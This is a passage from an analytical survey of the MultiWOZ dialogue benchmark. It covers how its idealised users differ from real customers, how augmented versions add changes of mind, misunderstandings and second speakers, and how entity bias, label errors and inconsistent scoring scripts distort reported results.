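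These conversations involved no real customers, yet they average about 36 turns, more than two and a half times as many as in MultiWOZ. Some of the extra turns come from the new domain, where callers read out identity numbers a few digits at a time. Scores also fell sharply. One model, SPACE, had a joint goal accuracy of 57.5% on MultiWOZ and 22.7% on SpokenWOZ, where the callers' turns also contain speech-recognition errors. Idealised users therefore do not explain the whole difference between MultiWOZ and a call centre.

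*Information Extraction and Human-Robot Dialogue towards Real-life Tasks* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes some of the extra turns in real calls. In calls to the phone company China Mobile, people asked each other to repeat things, confirmed what they had heard, or interrupted with a short interjection while the agent was talking. Liu and colleagues removed or merged these turns before training their system, which reduced the number of turns by 15%. This was sensible, since a program that reads only text has no useful reply to an "mm", but it also moved the data slightly closer to the happy path.

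The China Mobile customers were in one respect easier to serve than MultiWOZ's tourists, because they usually identified the product they meant in a single turn. The system therefore did not need to build up a dialogue state over several turns. A tracker that loses points on MultiWOZ because it has dropped the price range by the sixth turn might never have that problem at a phone company.

Real conversations can be short. *CID-GraphRAG* (2025) uses 268 real conversations with drivers about vehicle stickers, which average 5.9 turns. In *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from industrial customer-service data in which each category averages between 3.5 and 6.6 turns. They consider strong scores on existing benchmarks a weak indicator of whether a system is ready for real customers, but evidently not because the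 customer-service conversations are short.

### Writing to a person or a machine

MultiWOZ's tourists wrote to human clerks, while users of a deployed system usually know that they are dealing with a program. *A Case Study of User Communication Styles with Customer Service Agents* (Hewitt and Beaver, 2020) compares 16,794 written chats between real customers of one financial company and human agents with 27,674 chats between its customers and a virtual agent that identified itself as one. Customers averaged 14.33 words per turn with a person and 9.11 with the virtual agent, or 7.74 if clicks on suggested answers are counted as zero words. They averaged 5.12 turns with a person and 3.06 in chats that the virtual agent handled alone. They also thanked human agents about four times as often per turn. MultiWOZ's users averaged 11.75 words per turn, which is between the figures for the two groups.

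Unlike the call-centre comparison, this one keeps the company and the medium constant. However, the chats with people date from 2017 and those with the virtual agent from 2020. The virtual agent also passed 30% of its customers on to a human, so the ones it kept may have had easier questions. Hewitt and Beaver, whose company builds such agents, looked into the difference because virtual agents they had trained on chats between people sometimes had surprising gaps in understanding once customers used them, even though the chats came from the same company.

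### Real bookings beside MultiWOZ

No study appears to have compared MultiWOZ with real users making the same kinds of booking in writing. The closest is *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024), which compares EmoWoZ with 555 conversations from a week of normal use of an automated appointment system run by the researchers' employer. The customers were either negotiating an appointment or trying to reach the right department. EmoWoZ consists of MultiWOZ's dialogues and about 1,000 others, with labels for the user's emotions.

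The real customers used 3.1 words or word-like units per turn, compared with 10.6 in EmoWoZ. About 8% of their turns nearly repeated an earlier one, compared with 2.1% in EmoWoZ. They often asked for a human, which almost never happens in EmoWoZ. In one conversation, a customer said they could only come after 6 pm because of work, but the system still offered the next free slot. A recruited user playing a tourist in MultiWOZ could accept that slot and move on to finding a restaurant. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues think that real urgency explains most of the differences.

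That is plausible for the repetition and the requests for a human. It is less convincing for turn length, since people who are asked whether Tuesday suits them can just say no. The real conversations also contain sounds such as "uh", so at least some were probably spoken. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues chose these two kinds of conversation because they are especially prone to frustration. Their published figures imply that about a third of the customers were frustrated, which is probably a higher share than for the service as a whole.

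Hernandez Caralt and colleagues also ran a model trained on EmoWoZ's emotion labels on the real conversations. This is the nearest thing to a test of how well learning from MultiWOZ's users transfers to real ones. The model identified 52% of the frustrated customers when given only the customer's last message, and 34% when given the whole conversation. GPT-4o, given the whole conversation and a description of the task but no examples, identified 96%. The model trained on EmoWoZ was far smaller, and its labels covered emotions in general, so the dataset does not explain the whole gap. But the researchers also found that frustrated customers seldom swore or insulted the system, and that frustration often showed in repetition and context instead. The company's own detector, which searched for swearing and insults, identified 1% of the frustrated customers.

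## Changes of mind, misunderstandings and other missing behaviour

A benchmark that leaves out a kind of conversation can still rank systems correctly if the systems that do best on the conversations it includes also do best on the missing ones. The harm from the omission depends on how differently systems handle the missing conversations and how often these occur in real use.

Suppose that a share $w_k$ of real dialogues are of kind $k$, and that a system succeeds in a share $s_k$ of those. Its success with real users is then the weighted average

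$$S = \sum_k w_k\, s_k \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

A test set with no dialogues of some kind in effect sets their weight to zero. To take an invented example with only two kinds, let system A succeed in 95% of smooth dialogues and 40% of difficult ones, and system B in 90% and 70%. If a share $q$ of dialogues are difficult, then

$$S_A = 0.95(1-q) + 0.40q = 0.95 - 0.55q$$

$$S_B = 0.90(1-q) + 0.70q = 0.90 - 0.20q$$

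| Share of difficult dialogues | Success of A | Success of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| 14.3% | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| 18% | 85.1% | 86.4% |
| 30% | 78.5% | 84.0% |

A leads by 5 points on a test without difficult dialogues, but B is the better system once more than about 14% of dialogues are difficult. If A leads by $a$ points on smooth dialogues and B leads by $b$ points on difficult ones, the order reverses when the share of difficult dialogues passes $q^* = a/(a+b)$, here $5/(5+30)$. Leads are small near the top of a benchmark, so even rarer difficult dialogues can reverse the order. If A led by only 1 point on smooth dialogues, B would be better once slightly more than 3% were difficult.

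Several groups have added missing behaviour to MultiWOZ to test how systems handle it. Their results give some idea of how far success falls on such dialogues, but much less idea of how common such dialogues are.

### Late changes of mind

MultiWOZ's tourists sometimes change a request, usually because the clerk has just refused it, as with the table at 15:45. They rarely revisit anything already settled, whereas a person planning a real trip might book a taxi and then remember that they have to stop somewhere else first.

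Kim, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Oh My Mistake!*, call a message of this kind a turnback utterance, and they added one to the end of the test dialogues in MultiWOZ 2.1. They copied the last turn, picked a slot at random from the final dialogue state, gave it another value from the ontology, and used a template to word the change. In one dialogue, the customer has booked a taxi for 11:45 and said goodbye. The added message reads "Wait, it might be better to change taxi leave at to 15:00." In a version with two changes, the customer also picks a new destination. The tracker records the new destination but keeps 11:45, so the taxi would come more than three hours early.

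The table shows joint goal accuracy for four trackers when the customer makes one late change. For the last column, Kim and colleagues added changes to between 30% and 100% of the training dialogues, and the figure is for whichever share worked best.

| Tracker | Original test | Change added to every test dialogue | The same, after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer-DST | 54.47 | 49.84 | 52.32 |
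| TRADE | 49.55 | 44.05 | 46.36 |
| TRADE with extra generated training dialogues | 50.21 | 44.49 | 46.73 |
| SUMBT | 46.99 | 42.72 | 46.04 |

The falls of four to six points look modest because each dialogue gained only one turn. The original test dialogues average 7.36 customer turns, by the count of Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-User Dialogue*, so roughly seven-eighths of the turns in the altered test are the old ones. If Transformer-DST did as well on those as before, its accuracy on the added turns, in per cent, was about

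$$8.36 \times 49.84 - 7.36 \times 54.47 \approx 16$$

The same calculation gives about 37% after retraining. That may be close to the best we can expect so late in a conversation, since the tracker that Kim, Yoon and colleagues ran got only about 36% of final states right. So retraining may have nearly solved this form of the problem.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the dataset is at fault, not the design of the trackers. The recovery supports this, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. They wrote separate templates for training and testing so that the tracker could not memorise sentences, yet every template uses the same wording, "change" followed by the domain and slot, then "to" and the new value. A tracker could learn to respond to that wording without learning to follow a customer who writes "actually my sister's driving us there, so we only need the cab back".

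The initial failure also has more than one possible explanation. Kim and colleagues regard their templates as the easiest case, since the message explicitly names the domain, the slot and the value. But "change taxi leave at to 15:00" is not normal English, and it comes after the customer has said goodbye, a point where a tracker trained on MultiWOZ will have seen little new information. They did not test an equally late and clumsy message that added a request without changing an old one, which would have helped to show how far the failure came from the change itself rather than from the wording or timing.

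The reversal in the invented example also occurs in real results for TRADE. On the original test, the version trained on unaltered dialogues beats the version trained with a change of mind in every dialogue, by 49.55 to 48.81. When 30% of the test dialogues contain a change, the two tie at 47.82. At 50%, the version trained with changes of mind leads by 47.24 to 46.52. The better version for a booking service therefore depends on how often its customers change their minds after settling something, which Kim and colleagues do not estimate.

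They also tried customers who changed a value and then changed it back. Trackers did relatively well here, but only because a tracker that ignored both messages would still end with the right state.

Four years before MultiWOZ, *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge*, by Henderson, Thomson and Williams, added changing goals to a shared test for trackers of spoken dialogue. MultiWOZ has more domains and far more dialogues, but apparently fewer late changes of goal relative to its size.

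### Complaints about the system's mistakes

According to Steindl and colleagues, Puhai Yang and colleagues noted in 2022 that MultiWOZ also lacks negative feedback, meaning the customer's objections when the system gets something wrong. Human clerks seldom book the wrong day, so the tourists had little to object to, and recorded dialogues cannot include objections to the mistakes of a system tested years later.

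This omission can make a system look worse than it is. In the first worked example of joint goal accuracy, the tracker kept the table at 15:45 after the tourist asked for 11:45. A real customer who heard the system confirm 15:45 would probably say "no, 11:45", and a competent tracker would then correct the slot. The recorded tourist doesn't mention the error, so it may remain in the state and make every later turn count as wrong.

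The omission can also make a system look better than it is, because a tracker trained on few complaints may handle them badly. If it treats "no, not Tuesday" as a request for Tuesday, the complaint makes matters worse. Many complaints also don't indicate the right value. The frustrated customers that Hernandez Caralt and colleagues studied often just repeated themselves or asked for a human.

A complaint can be hard to use even when its content is clear. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied feedback that people gave language models in ordinary conversations. They tested whether it helps to use what the person objected to, as well as the fact that they objected. It helped on a benchmark of short questions but not on one of longer, more complex questions. Task-oriented systems may benefit more, because correcting a departure day is much simpler than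 improving a long answer.

### Misunderstandings and their repair

CoPrUS, the method that Steindl and colleagues developed to take MultiWOZ off the happy path, adds misunderstandings together with their repair, the turns in which speakers notice and resolve a misunderstanding. The name stands for consistency-preserving utterance synthesis. The method adds three kinds of trouble, which the instructions to the language model illustrate with a customer ordering a game:

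| Type | What the customer does | Example | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-understanding | Fails to grasp the clerk's last message, notices at once and asks about it | The clerk asks whether 15 August works, and the customer asks what would happen on that date | 60% |
| Misunderstanding | Takes a message the wrong way, carries on, and notices later | The customer thought that payment was due on 15 August, but the date was for delivery | 20% |
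| Vaguely related question | Asks something on the topic that does not advance the task | The customer asks whether the clerk has ever played the game | 20% |

Steindl and colleagues define errors as departures from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, one of which is to say what is relevant at that moment. They therefore include vaguely related questions, which are hardly errors in the ordinary sense.

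The method works as follows:

1. It selects 18% of the dialogues at random, and a point in each after the clerk has spoken, but never after the clerk's first turn.
2. It draws one of the three types with the probabilities in the table.
3. The language model Llama 3.1, in its version with 70 billion parameters, reads up to five previous turns and writes the customer's confused message.
4. Llama then writes the clerk's reply. It sees the confused message and also the customer's next message from the original dialogue, so that the reply leads into it.
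5. The original dialogue resumes with its labels unchanged.

A second language model, Prometheus 2, scores each candidate message from 1 to 5 on how realistic it is and how well it follows the instructions. The method accepts the first candidate that scores 4 or 5, or the best of ten if none does. Steindl and colleagues altered nearly 1,900 dialogues across the training, development and test sets.

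The instructions prevent the customer from changing a request, so that the labels stay correct. They also allow only the customer to be confused. The clerk explains, the customer accepts the explanation, and the conversation continues. When a deployed system fails, it is often the system that is confused. On the Pittsburgh bus line, for example, SYS3 wrongly told real callers that a bus did not run. CoPrUS provides training examples of clerks explaining themselves, but none of clerks noticing that they have misunderstood the customer.

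### The rate of 18%

Steindl and colleagues had no count of misunderstandings in written bookings, so they reasoned from a study of spoken dialogue systems by Möller, Engelbrecht and Oulasvirta (2007). In that study, between 28% and 32% of conversations contained a communication error, depending on the situation. Without errors caused by speech recognition, the rate was 19%. Steindl and colleagues chose a slightly lower rate because a booking in everyday language should cause less confusion, though they expected the vaguely related questions they included to raise it again.

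This is a reasonable guess, but a difference of a few points could matter. In the invented example, system B beats system A by 1.3 points if 18% of dialogues are difficult, but loses by 1.5 if 10% are. Steindl and colleagues also had to assume the shares of the three types, which they say a study of real conversations could establish.

### The check on the automatic judge

Steindl and colleagues had volunteers rate 100 of the generated messages under nearly the same instructions as the judge, Prometheus 2. The judge had accepted half of these messages and rejected the other half. The volunteers gave the confused messages an average of 3.46 out of 5 and the repairs 4.20, both higher than the judge's averages. Steindl and colleagues conclude that the judge's ratings agree with people's well enough, and they are encouraged that it accepted a message the volunteers rejected in only 18% of cases.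 In another 33%, the judge rejected a message the volunteers accepted.

If these percentages are shares of all 100 messages, as the description suggests, the complete count is:

| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volunteers accepted | 32 | 33 |
| Volunteers rejected | 18 | 17 |

The volunteers therefore accepted 64% of the messages that the judge had passed and 66% of those it had failed. On this sample, the judge did no better than chance at predicting which messages the volunteers would accept. The messages may still be decent, since the volunteers accepted about two-thirds of them, but the filter does not seem to have improved them. Steindl and colleagues report that some illogical exchanges remained in the data, such as one in which the customer's confusion did not fit what they had understood earlier.

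### The near-null result

Steindl and colleagues then trained two trackers on each version of the data:

| Tracker | Joint goal accuracy, CoPrUS | Joint goal accuracy, original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SetSUMBT | 50.83 | 51.12 |
| t5-small | 53.04 | 52.67 |

One tracker lost 0.29 points and the other gained 0.37, differences small enough to be due to chance. Scores changed about as little for models that recognise what a message does and models that write replies, except for SC-GPT, a reply model whose BLEU score fell from 24.63 to 23.48.

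Steindl and colleagues tested whether generated text would spoil the training data, and they found that it did little harm. They state that they did not measure how well systems recover from errors, so the result is not evidence that misunderstandings hardly matter.

The scores could hardly have changed much anyway. The added customer turns, one in each of 18% of dialogues, make up about 2.4% of all customer turns. A tracker that got every added turn wrong but did as well as before on the rest would lose only about 1.2 points. The added turns also do not change the dialogue state, so a tracker that already had the state right could ignore the customer's confusion and lose nothing. A poor explanation from the system would not affect joint goal accuracy either.

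The interpretation also depends on the test set. Steindl and colleagues altered 18% of the test dialogues as well as the training ones. They never say which version they used for testing, but they describe comparing two datasets, which suggests that they tested each model on its own version. If so, the two columns come from slightly different tests. If they used the original test set for both, no model had to deal with a misunderstanding during testing.

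For changes of mind, Kim and colleagues trained a tracker on the original data and tested it on the altered test set. Neither reading provides that comparison for misunderstandings. A useful version would test only on altered dialogues and have people judge whether the system's explanation cleared up the confusion.

### Hesitation and self-correction in speech

Kim and colleagues added one narrow kind of behaviour, as did Steindl and colleagues. SpokenWOZ, the telephone counterpart of MultiWOZ, has several kinds that arose as people talked. In an example from Si and colleagues, a caller reads out an identity number in groups of four digits. The caller says "7 5 2 5", the agent repeats it, and the caller apologises and changes the last digit to 4. The system has to correct one digit of a number that is still incomplete.

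Other callers left the agent to work something out. One wanted a booking for "me, my parents and my grandparents", which makes five people. Another said that it was Friday and they would arrive tomorrow. A third asked for sushi, from which the agent inferred a Japanese restaurant. (Si and colleagues designed some of these indirect requests into the collection, so their frequency is no guide to real calls.)

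Even after training on these spoken dialogues, SPACE reached a joint goal accuracy of only 22.7%, about 35 points below its MultiWOZ score. The best tracker, which also used the sound of the caller's voice, reached 25.65%. Leaving out the slots that callers gave in pieces, such as identity numbers, raises SPACE's score to 27.0%, so these slots explain only about four of the 35 points. Speech-recognition errors and indirect requests must account for part of the rest, but Si and colleagues did not test the trackers on corrected transcripts, which would have shown how much is due to recognition errors alone.

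Si and colleagues also measured the Success rate of complete systems. They ran every system twice, once with the correct dialogue state supplied and once without:

| System | Success rate, correct state supplied | Success rate, state worked out by the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SPACE | 57.6 | 50.6 |
| InstructGPT | 56.9 | 18.5 |
| ChatGPT | 39.5 | 13.8 |

InstructGPT and ChatGPT, two early OpenAI language models, were given instructions but not trained on the dialogues. InstructGPT nearly matched SPACE when it was given what the caller wanted, so its main difficulty was working that out from the conversation. It often filled slots nobody had mentioned or copied the speech recogniser's errors. Both models are now very old, so these figures are a poor guide to how a current model would score.

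Callers in SpokenWOZ hesitate and correct themselves, but the dataset still has some of MultiWOZ's tidiness. Only 250 of 1,520 applicants passed a test of whether they could complete the task and sound natural. Si and colleagues then removed recordings in which the speakers communicated poorly or did not achieve the goal, so the calls that broke down are missing.

### Small talk and a second customer

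MultiWOZ's tourists also talk only about their task. Yu, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *A Chit-Chats Enhanced Task-Oriented Dialogue Corpora for Fuse-Motive Conversation Systems*, attribute this to workers following a specification, and they built a dataset in which customers drift into small talk, using Chinese collections instead of MultiWOZ. Their program split task dialogues and casual chats into a history and a current exchange, then combined the history of one with the current exchange of the other. The method needs no writers, but the digressions are unrelated to what came before. A customer who has just asked about hotels near a tourist attraction can switch to a different subject, whereas real small talk at an information desk is probably about the trip. Yu and colleagues expect their dialogues to be of lower quality than ones written by people.

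*Multi-User MultiWOZ* (Jo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adds a second customer and small talk to MultiWOZ dialogues. Jo and colleagues first watched pairs of people use a voice assistant together to find gifts or news. The pairs asked each other questions, chatted, weighed options and mentioned friends by name. The researchers then paid workers to expand each of the first four customer messages in a MultiWOZ dialogue into a short chat between two people, ending in the original request. In a sample of 300 chats, 23% contained social chatter, 24% had one customer asking the other for a detail, and only 2% contained deliberation over options. One worker wrote both parts, so there was no real disagreement to settle.

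Jo and colleagues trained several small language models to condense chats between customers into a single request. In one chat, the customers want a postcode, and one asks the other "how are you going to fix my empty stomach?" before they settle on an Indian restaurant near their nightclub. One model left the postcode out of its request, and another left out the restaurant. When two customers first said Thursday and then agreed on Wednesday, one model's request was for a train on Thursday.

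To measure the effect on tracking, they trained a model to recognise what the customers wanted to do, such as finding a hotel or booking a train, and compared three ways of handling the chats:

| Training | Input during the test | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One customer | The chat, run together as one message | 71.8 |
| One customer | The chat, first condensed into one request | 79.8 |
| Two customers | The chat as it stands | 66.8 |

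Training on the new behaviour gave the worst result, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found with changes of mind. Jo and colleagues suspect that the model was too simple and the data too limited to learn how two people talk. That is much harder to learn than a template containing the word "change". Jo and colleagues did not report the same model's score on the original single-customer messages, so the total drop in score caused by the second customer is unknown.

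Song and colleagues measured that drop in accuracy for language models not trained on MultiWOZ dialogues. They had GPT-4o write a remark by a friend of the customer at most turns of the 1,000 test dialogues and told it not to alter any slot. GPT-4o then checked its own remarks, and they left out any that failed three times. The scores are joint goal accuracy averaged over five domains.

| Model | One customer | Change with a second customer |
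| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.08 | −3.26 |
| GPT-4o | 57.82 | −3.54 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.52 | −1.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35.26 | −2.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.96 | −1.06 |

Every model did worse. Song and colleagues stress that GPT-4o and Claude lost the most points, but those models also had the highest original scores. The losses range from 3% to 7% of each model's original score, and Gemini's is the largest. In one dialogue, the customer asked about a hotel called Warkworth House, and the model no longer recorded the hotel's name after the friend wondered about its history.

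Some of the remarks might have changed what the customers wanted, in which case the model would lose points for correct answers. Three members of the research group checked 100 dialogues and found that the slots stayed consistent in 94.5% of them. They were strict, and objected to a friend's request for free parking "for both of us" because it could mean two spaces. GPT-4o still lost 3.60 points on 100 dialogues without such problems, so inconsistent slots do not explain the fall.

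Some of the detailed figures are hard to reconcile, however. GPT-4o's accuracy on values that it only had to copy from the customer's message fell by 40.6 points, while Claude's fell by 0.3. Yet GPT-4o's joint goal accuracy fell by only 3.54 points, about the same as Claude's, when such a large drop in copying accuracy should have lowered it far more. The general direction is believable because it was the same for all five models, but the exact sizes deserve some caution. All five models are also out of date, and newer ones may be harder to distract.

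### The realism of the added turns

Labels are expensive, so every altered version of MultiWOZ except SpokenWOZ adds only behaviour that leaves the old labels valid or changes them in a way that a program can work out. In Steindl and colleagues' version, the customer recovers from the confusion within one exchange. In Song and colleagues' version, the second customer agrees with the first about every slot, and in Kim and colleagues' version, the customer changes nothing until everything else has finished. In a real conversation, a misunderstanding about the price might lead the customer to choose another hotel, and a friend who dislikes Indian food might make the customer restart the search.

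Song and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that real groups would probably cause larger falls, since even minor remarks lowered scores somewhat. That seems likely for arguments between friends, but the reasoning does not hold in general. Added text can be harder for a system than real conversation because it is stilted or comes at an odd moment, which may explain some of the fall in score. A second person can also help, for instance by reminding the first to ask for the reference number.

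Asking people to rate the realism of a dialogue does not settle the matter. Jo and colleagues had workers rate, from 1 to 5, how likely the customers' messages were to occur in real interactions with an agent:

| Dialogues | Realism |
| --- | --- |
| Original MultiWOZ | 4.68 |
| MultiWOZ with two customers, both written by one worker | 4.47 |
| Conversations between actual pairs of people | 4.20 |

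The difference between the two versions of MultiWOZ was not statistically significant, but the raters found the actual pairs less realistic than the invented ones. Jo and colleagues think ordinary people are bad at making up a shared scenario and acting it out together. The pairs were indeed doing assigned tasks, and they were looking for gifts and news instead of hotels, so the comparison is imperfect. Another possible reason is that raters consider a conversation realistic when it is fluent and easy to follow. If so, dialogues would be rated highly partly for staying on the happy path, and the volunteers who scored CoPrUS's messages may have had the same preference.

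## Repeated names, wrong labels and inconsistent scoring

Some of MultiWOZ's faults would distort its scores even if the tourists behaved like real customers. The same names keep coming up, many labels are wrong, and research groups have calculated the same scores in different ways. Some of these faults raise scores, some lower them, and some make it impossible to compare two published scores.

### Cambridge as the default destination

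In *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ*, Qian, Beirami and colleagues (2021) counted how often each slot takes each value. Cambridge accounts for 8,086 of the 16,138 train destinations, although 13 different destinations are possible. A tracker that knew only that the tourist had named a destination could guess Cambridge and be right about half the time, compared with about 8% if all 13 were equally common.

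Qian and colleagues call this entity bias. One of their measures compares the most common value with an even spread. If a slot has $R$ possible values and the most common one has share $r_{\max}$, the measure is

$$\frac{H_\infty}{H_0} = \log_R \frac{1}{r_{\max}}$$

The score is 1 when all values are equally common and 0 when only one occurs. Train destinations score 0.269 and the day of a hotel booking scores 0.954. Whether the hotel has internet scores 0.053, because nearly every tourist who mentions internet wants it.

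A tracker built on a language model writes each value piece by piece, so it can produce a familiar name from memory after reading only part of the request. In one of Qian and colleagues' examples, a tourist looking for a train gives the day. SimpleTOD, a tracker based on GPT-2, correctly records Wednesday but also records Cambridge as the destination, although nobody has mentioned it. The guess is wrong here, but guessing Cambridge would score a point whenever a tourist had said it and the tracker had misread it.

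The test set can hardly expose this habit because it contains the same names as the training set. Nekvinda and Dušek found that 174 of the 1,000 test goals also occur in the training or development set, as does every slot value in the test set. In theory, a system could memorise the whole database and never query it.

To see how much trackers rely on familiar names, Qian and colleagues replaced the names in the test set with ones that do not occur in the training set. The Bridge Guest House, for example, became the Best Western of Long Beach. The joint goal accuracy of DST-BART, a tracker based on the language model BART, fell from 56.0% to 27.0%. In one dialogue that the tracker had handled correctly before, it recorded names that appeared nowhere in the conversation.

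Entity bias therefore raises scores, but probably by less than 29 points, because one missed hotel name makes every later turn wrong and some of the new names may be harder to recognise for other reasons. How misleading the original score is also depends on where the system will be used. An information desk in Cambridge gets asked about the same hotels every day, so knowing their names is useful. Qian and colleagues say that the bias is not strictly an error, since it partly reflects real facts. The original score is much more misleading for a company that wants to use the tracker in another town.

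### The effect of wrong labels

Suppose that 10% of test turns have random errors in their labels. A perfect tracker would then score about 90%, because it would disagree with the label at each of those turns. More generally, if a tracker is right at a share $a$ of turns and a share $e$ of the labels are wrong, then

$$\text{score} \approx a(1-e)$$

as long as the tracker's mistakes hardly ever coincide with the labels' mistakes. With $e$ at 10%, trackers that are really right at 84% and 80% of turns score 75.6% and 72.0%. Random errors lower every score and slightly narrow the gaps, but on a large enough test they leave the ranking alone.

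A few mistakes can give 10% of the turns a wrong dialogue state, because the state accumulates from turn to turn. If each turn of a seven-turn dialogue has a 2.5% chance of introducing a mistake that stays until the end, about 9.5% of turns have a wrong state.

Systematic labelling errors can make a less accurate tracker score higher than a more accurate one. In an example from *MultiWOZ 2.4* (Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz, 2021), a tourist asks for a train after 10:00, but the old label gives the departure time as 10:15. Suppose the labellers always added 15 minutes like this, and it affected 10% of turns. A tracker trained on such labels could learn to add the 15 minutes and score 100%, while a tracker that recorded what the tourist said would score 90%.

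### Five versions of the labels

Researchers have corrected the labels several times. *MultiWOZ 2.1* (2019) reports "substantial noise" in the original state labels and presents a new set. *MultiWOZ 2.2* (Zang, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) corrects further errors in 17.3% of utterances. *MultiWOZ 2.3* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2020) also required the state labels to agree with the labels for what each turn does. For version 2.4, Ye and colleagues went back to 2.1 and spent a month going through its development and test sets twice. They left the training labels unchanged to encourage trackers that can cope with noise.

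Ye and colleagues list the joint goal accuracy of two trackers on every version:

| Version | Main change to the state labels | SUMBT | TRADE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | Original labels | 48.81 | 48.62 |
| 2.1 | Corrections at about 40% of turns | 49.01 | 45.60 |
| 2.2 | Further corrections in 17.3% of utterances | 49.70 | 46.60 |
| 2.3 | Agreement with the labels for what each turn does | 52.90 | 49.20 |
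| 2.4 | Corrections to 2.1 at about 41% of development and test turns | 61.86 | 55.05 |

SUMBT scored 13 points higher on MultiWOZ 2.4 than on 2.0 without any improvement in its design. A new tracker that scored 60% on 2.4 would look much better than SUMBT if compared with SUMBT's score on 2.0, though it would be slightly worse.

The corrections also changed the ranking. Among eight trackers that Ye and colleagues compared, SOM-DST rose from fifth place on 2.1 to second on 2.4, and SimpleTOD fell from fourth to seventh. STAR (a tracker, not the dataset of the same name) led on both versions and gained the most, rising from 56.36% to 73.62%. Ye and colleagues built STAR and also decided what the correct labels were, which is a reason for some caution. However, five computer science students who compared the two sets of labels on 50 dialogues judged the new label better about 20% of the time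 and the old one better about 1% of the time.

In the test set, Ye and colleagues changed the state at 39.7% of turns. A tracker that agreed with their labels at every turn would therefore score only about 60% on version 2.1, roughly the same as the best trackers of the time. The tracker's actual score may be higher, since some changes only standardised a spelling.

STAR's scores suggest that trackers had learned some of the old mistakes. If STAR had been equally accurate on the changed and unchanged turns of version 2.4, the unchanged turns alone would have given it about 44% on version 2.1 ($0.603 \times 73.6$). It scored 56%, so either the unchanged turns were easier or STAR often reproduced labels that Ye and colleagues considered wrong.

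### Values that only the clerk mentioned

Many disagreements between labels reflect clerks' different practices rather than simple mistakes. The labels came from the clerks' search forms, and the clerks differed on whether to enter something they had said themselves. In two dialogues that Qian and colleagues compare, the tourist wants an architectural attraction in the centre, the clerk suggests All Saints Church, and the tourist accepts and asks for details. Only one of the two dialogue states includes the church's name. Qian and colleagues found inconsistencies of this sort in about 70% of dialogues.

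In *A Few-Shot Semantic Parser for Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, Campagna, Semnani and colleagues (2020) point out that the usual definition of a dialogue state can be read as covering only the slots the user mentions or the slots either side mentions.

Qian and colleagues resolved the inconsistency mostly by adding the missing values. Three trackers retrained on the new labels gained between 8.5 and 11.4 points over version 2.2. Ye and colleagues mostly removed values instead. For example, they delete the area from the state when a tourist accepts a museum that the clerk has described as central, though they keep the name of a place if the tourist asks for more information about it. Scores rose under both policies, so trackers seem to benefit from a consistent rule, whichever it is. However, a tracker that followed one rule perfectly would lose points under the other, as happened with the Cityroomz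 booking that Dey and colleagues describe.

Slots can also make a system look better than it is, because they leave out part of what people ask for. Campagna and colleagues quote a tourist who has heard that 14 trains arrive by 12:45 and asks for the latest one that will still get there in time. The state can record the 12:45 but not "the latest", so a tracker that records only the time gets full marks, even if the system then books a much earlier train. Campagna and colleagues relabelled the test set in their own programming language, which can express such requests, and found that it could represent 98% of the turns.

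### How much of the conversation a system needs

A long conversation should test whether a system remembers what happened earlier. Mosig, Vlasov and Nichol (2020), in *Where is the context?*, argue that MultiWOZ hardly does so. They trained models to predict the clerk's next move, such as recommending a hotel or asking for a day, and varied how much of the conversation the models could see. The models saw either the last ten events or only the last two, which are the tourist's latest message and the clerk's move before it. The table gives F1 on the test dialogues:

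| Model | Ten events | Two events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM, given labels for each move | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| TED, given labels for each move | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| TED, given the text | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The scores are low partly because a clerk with several suitable restaurants can reasonably recommend one, list them all or ask another question. The data include only one of these choices, so a model that makes another loses points for a good move. Mosig and colleagues therefore tried a simplified set of 1,691 dialogues in which the same history always led to the same move. Scores were much higher, but the shorter history again made almost no difference. The LSTM scored 0.92 with ten events and 0.93 with two.

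Mosig and colleagues conclude that MultiWOZ's dialogues are nearly independent of their history. This is plausible for choosing the type of move. When a tourist picks a hotel for five nights, the clerk should clearly ask for the day and the number of people. But they removed from their data the values an assistant needs to make a booking. When a tourist asks for a taxi from the hotel to the restaurant, the system needs both names from earlier in the dialogue. The result suggests that a system that retains little of the dialogue can score too well on choosing its next move, but it doesn't show that such a system could track the dialogue state. This fault is also harder to separate from the happy path than the others, since tourists who settle one detail at a time rarely give the clerk a reason to refer to earlier turns.

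### Thirteen systems under one script

Most scores for replies come from scripts that research groups adapted for their own use. Nekvinda and Dušek examined 13 systems and found differences at nearly every step of the scoring.

Before calculating BLEU, researchers replace names, prices and other details in the recorded replies with placeholders. The 13 systems did this in five different styles. For example, when an attraction has free entrance, some styles keep the word "free" and others replace it. Only 17.5% of the replies that contain placeholders came out the same in every style, so groups were scoring their systems against different reference texts. The choice of style can change a BLEU score by about two points and reverse the ranking of two systems. MarCo beats UniConv by 19.0 to 17.9 when measured against one style, but UniConv wins by 18.0 to 17.1 against another.

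The scripts for Inform and Success also follow different rules. A reply contains only a placeholder for a restaurant's name, so the script has to work out from the dialogue state which restaurants the system could mean. Suppose that the user wants a cheap Chinese restaurant, but the system has missed the word "cheap". Its state matches ten restaurants, and four of them are cheap. The outcome then depends on the script:

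| Rule | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| All matching restaurants must suit the user | Failure |
| At least one must suit the user | Success |
| The script picks one at random, and it must suit the user | Success 40% of the time |

Some scripts were lenient in other ways. If the state included the name of a place, they ignored the other search requirements, so a mistake about the price did not affect the score. Some also used the correct domain at each turn instead of working it out from the system's output.

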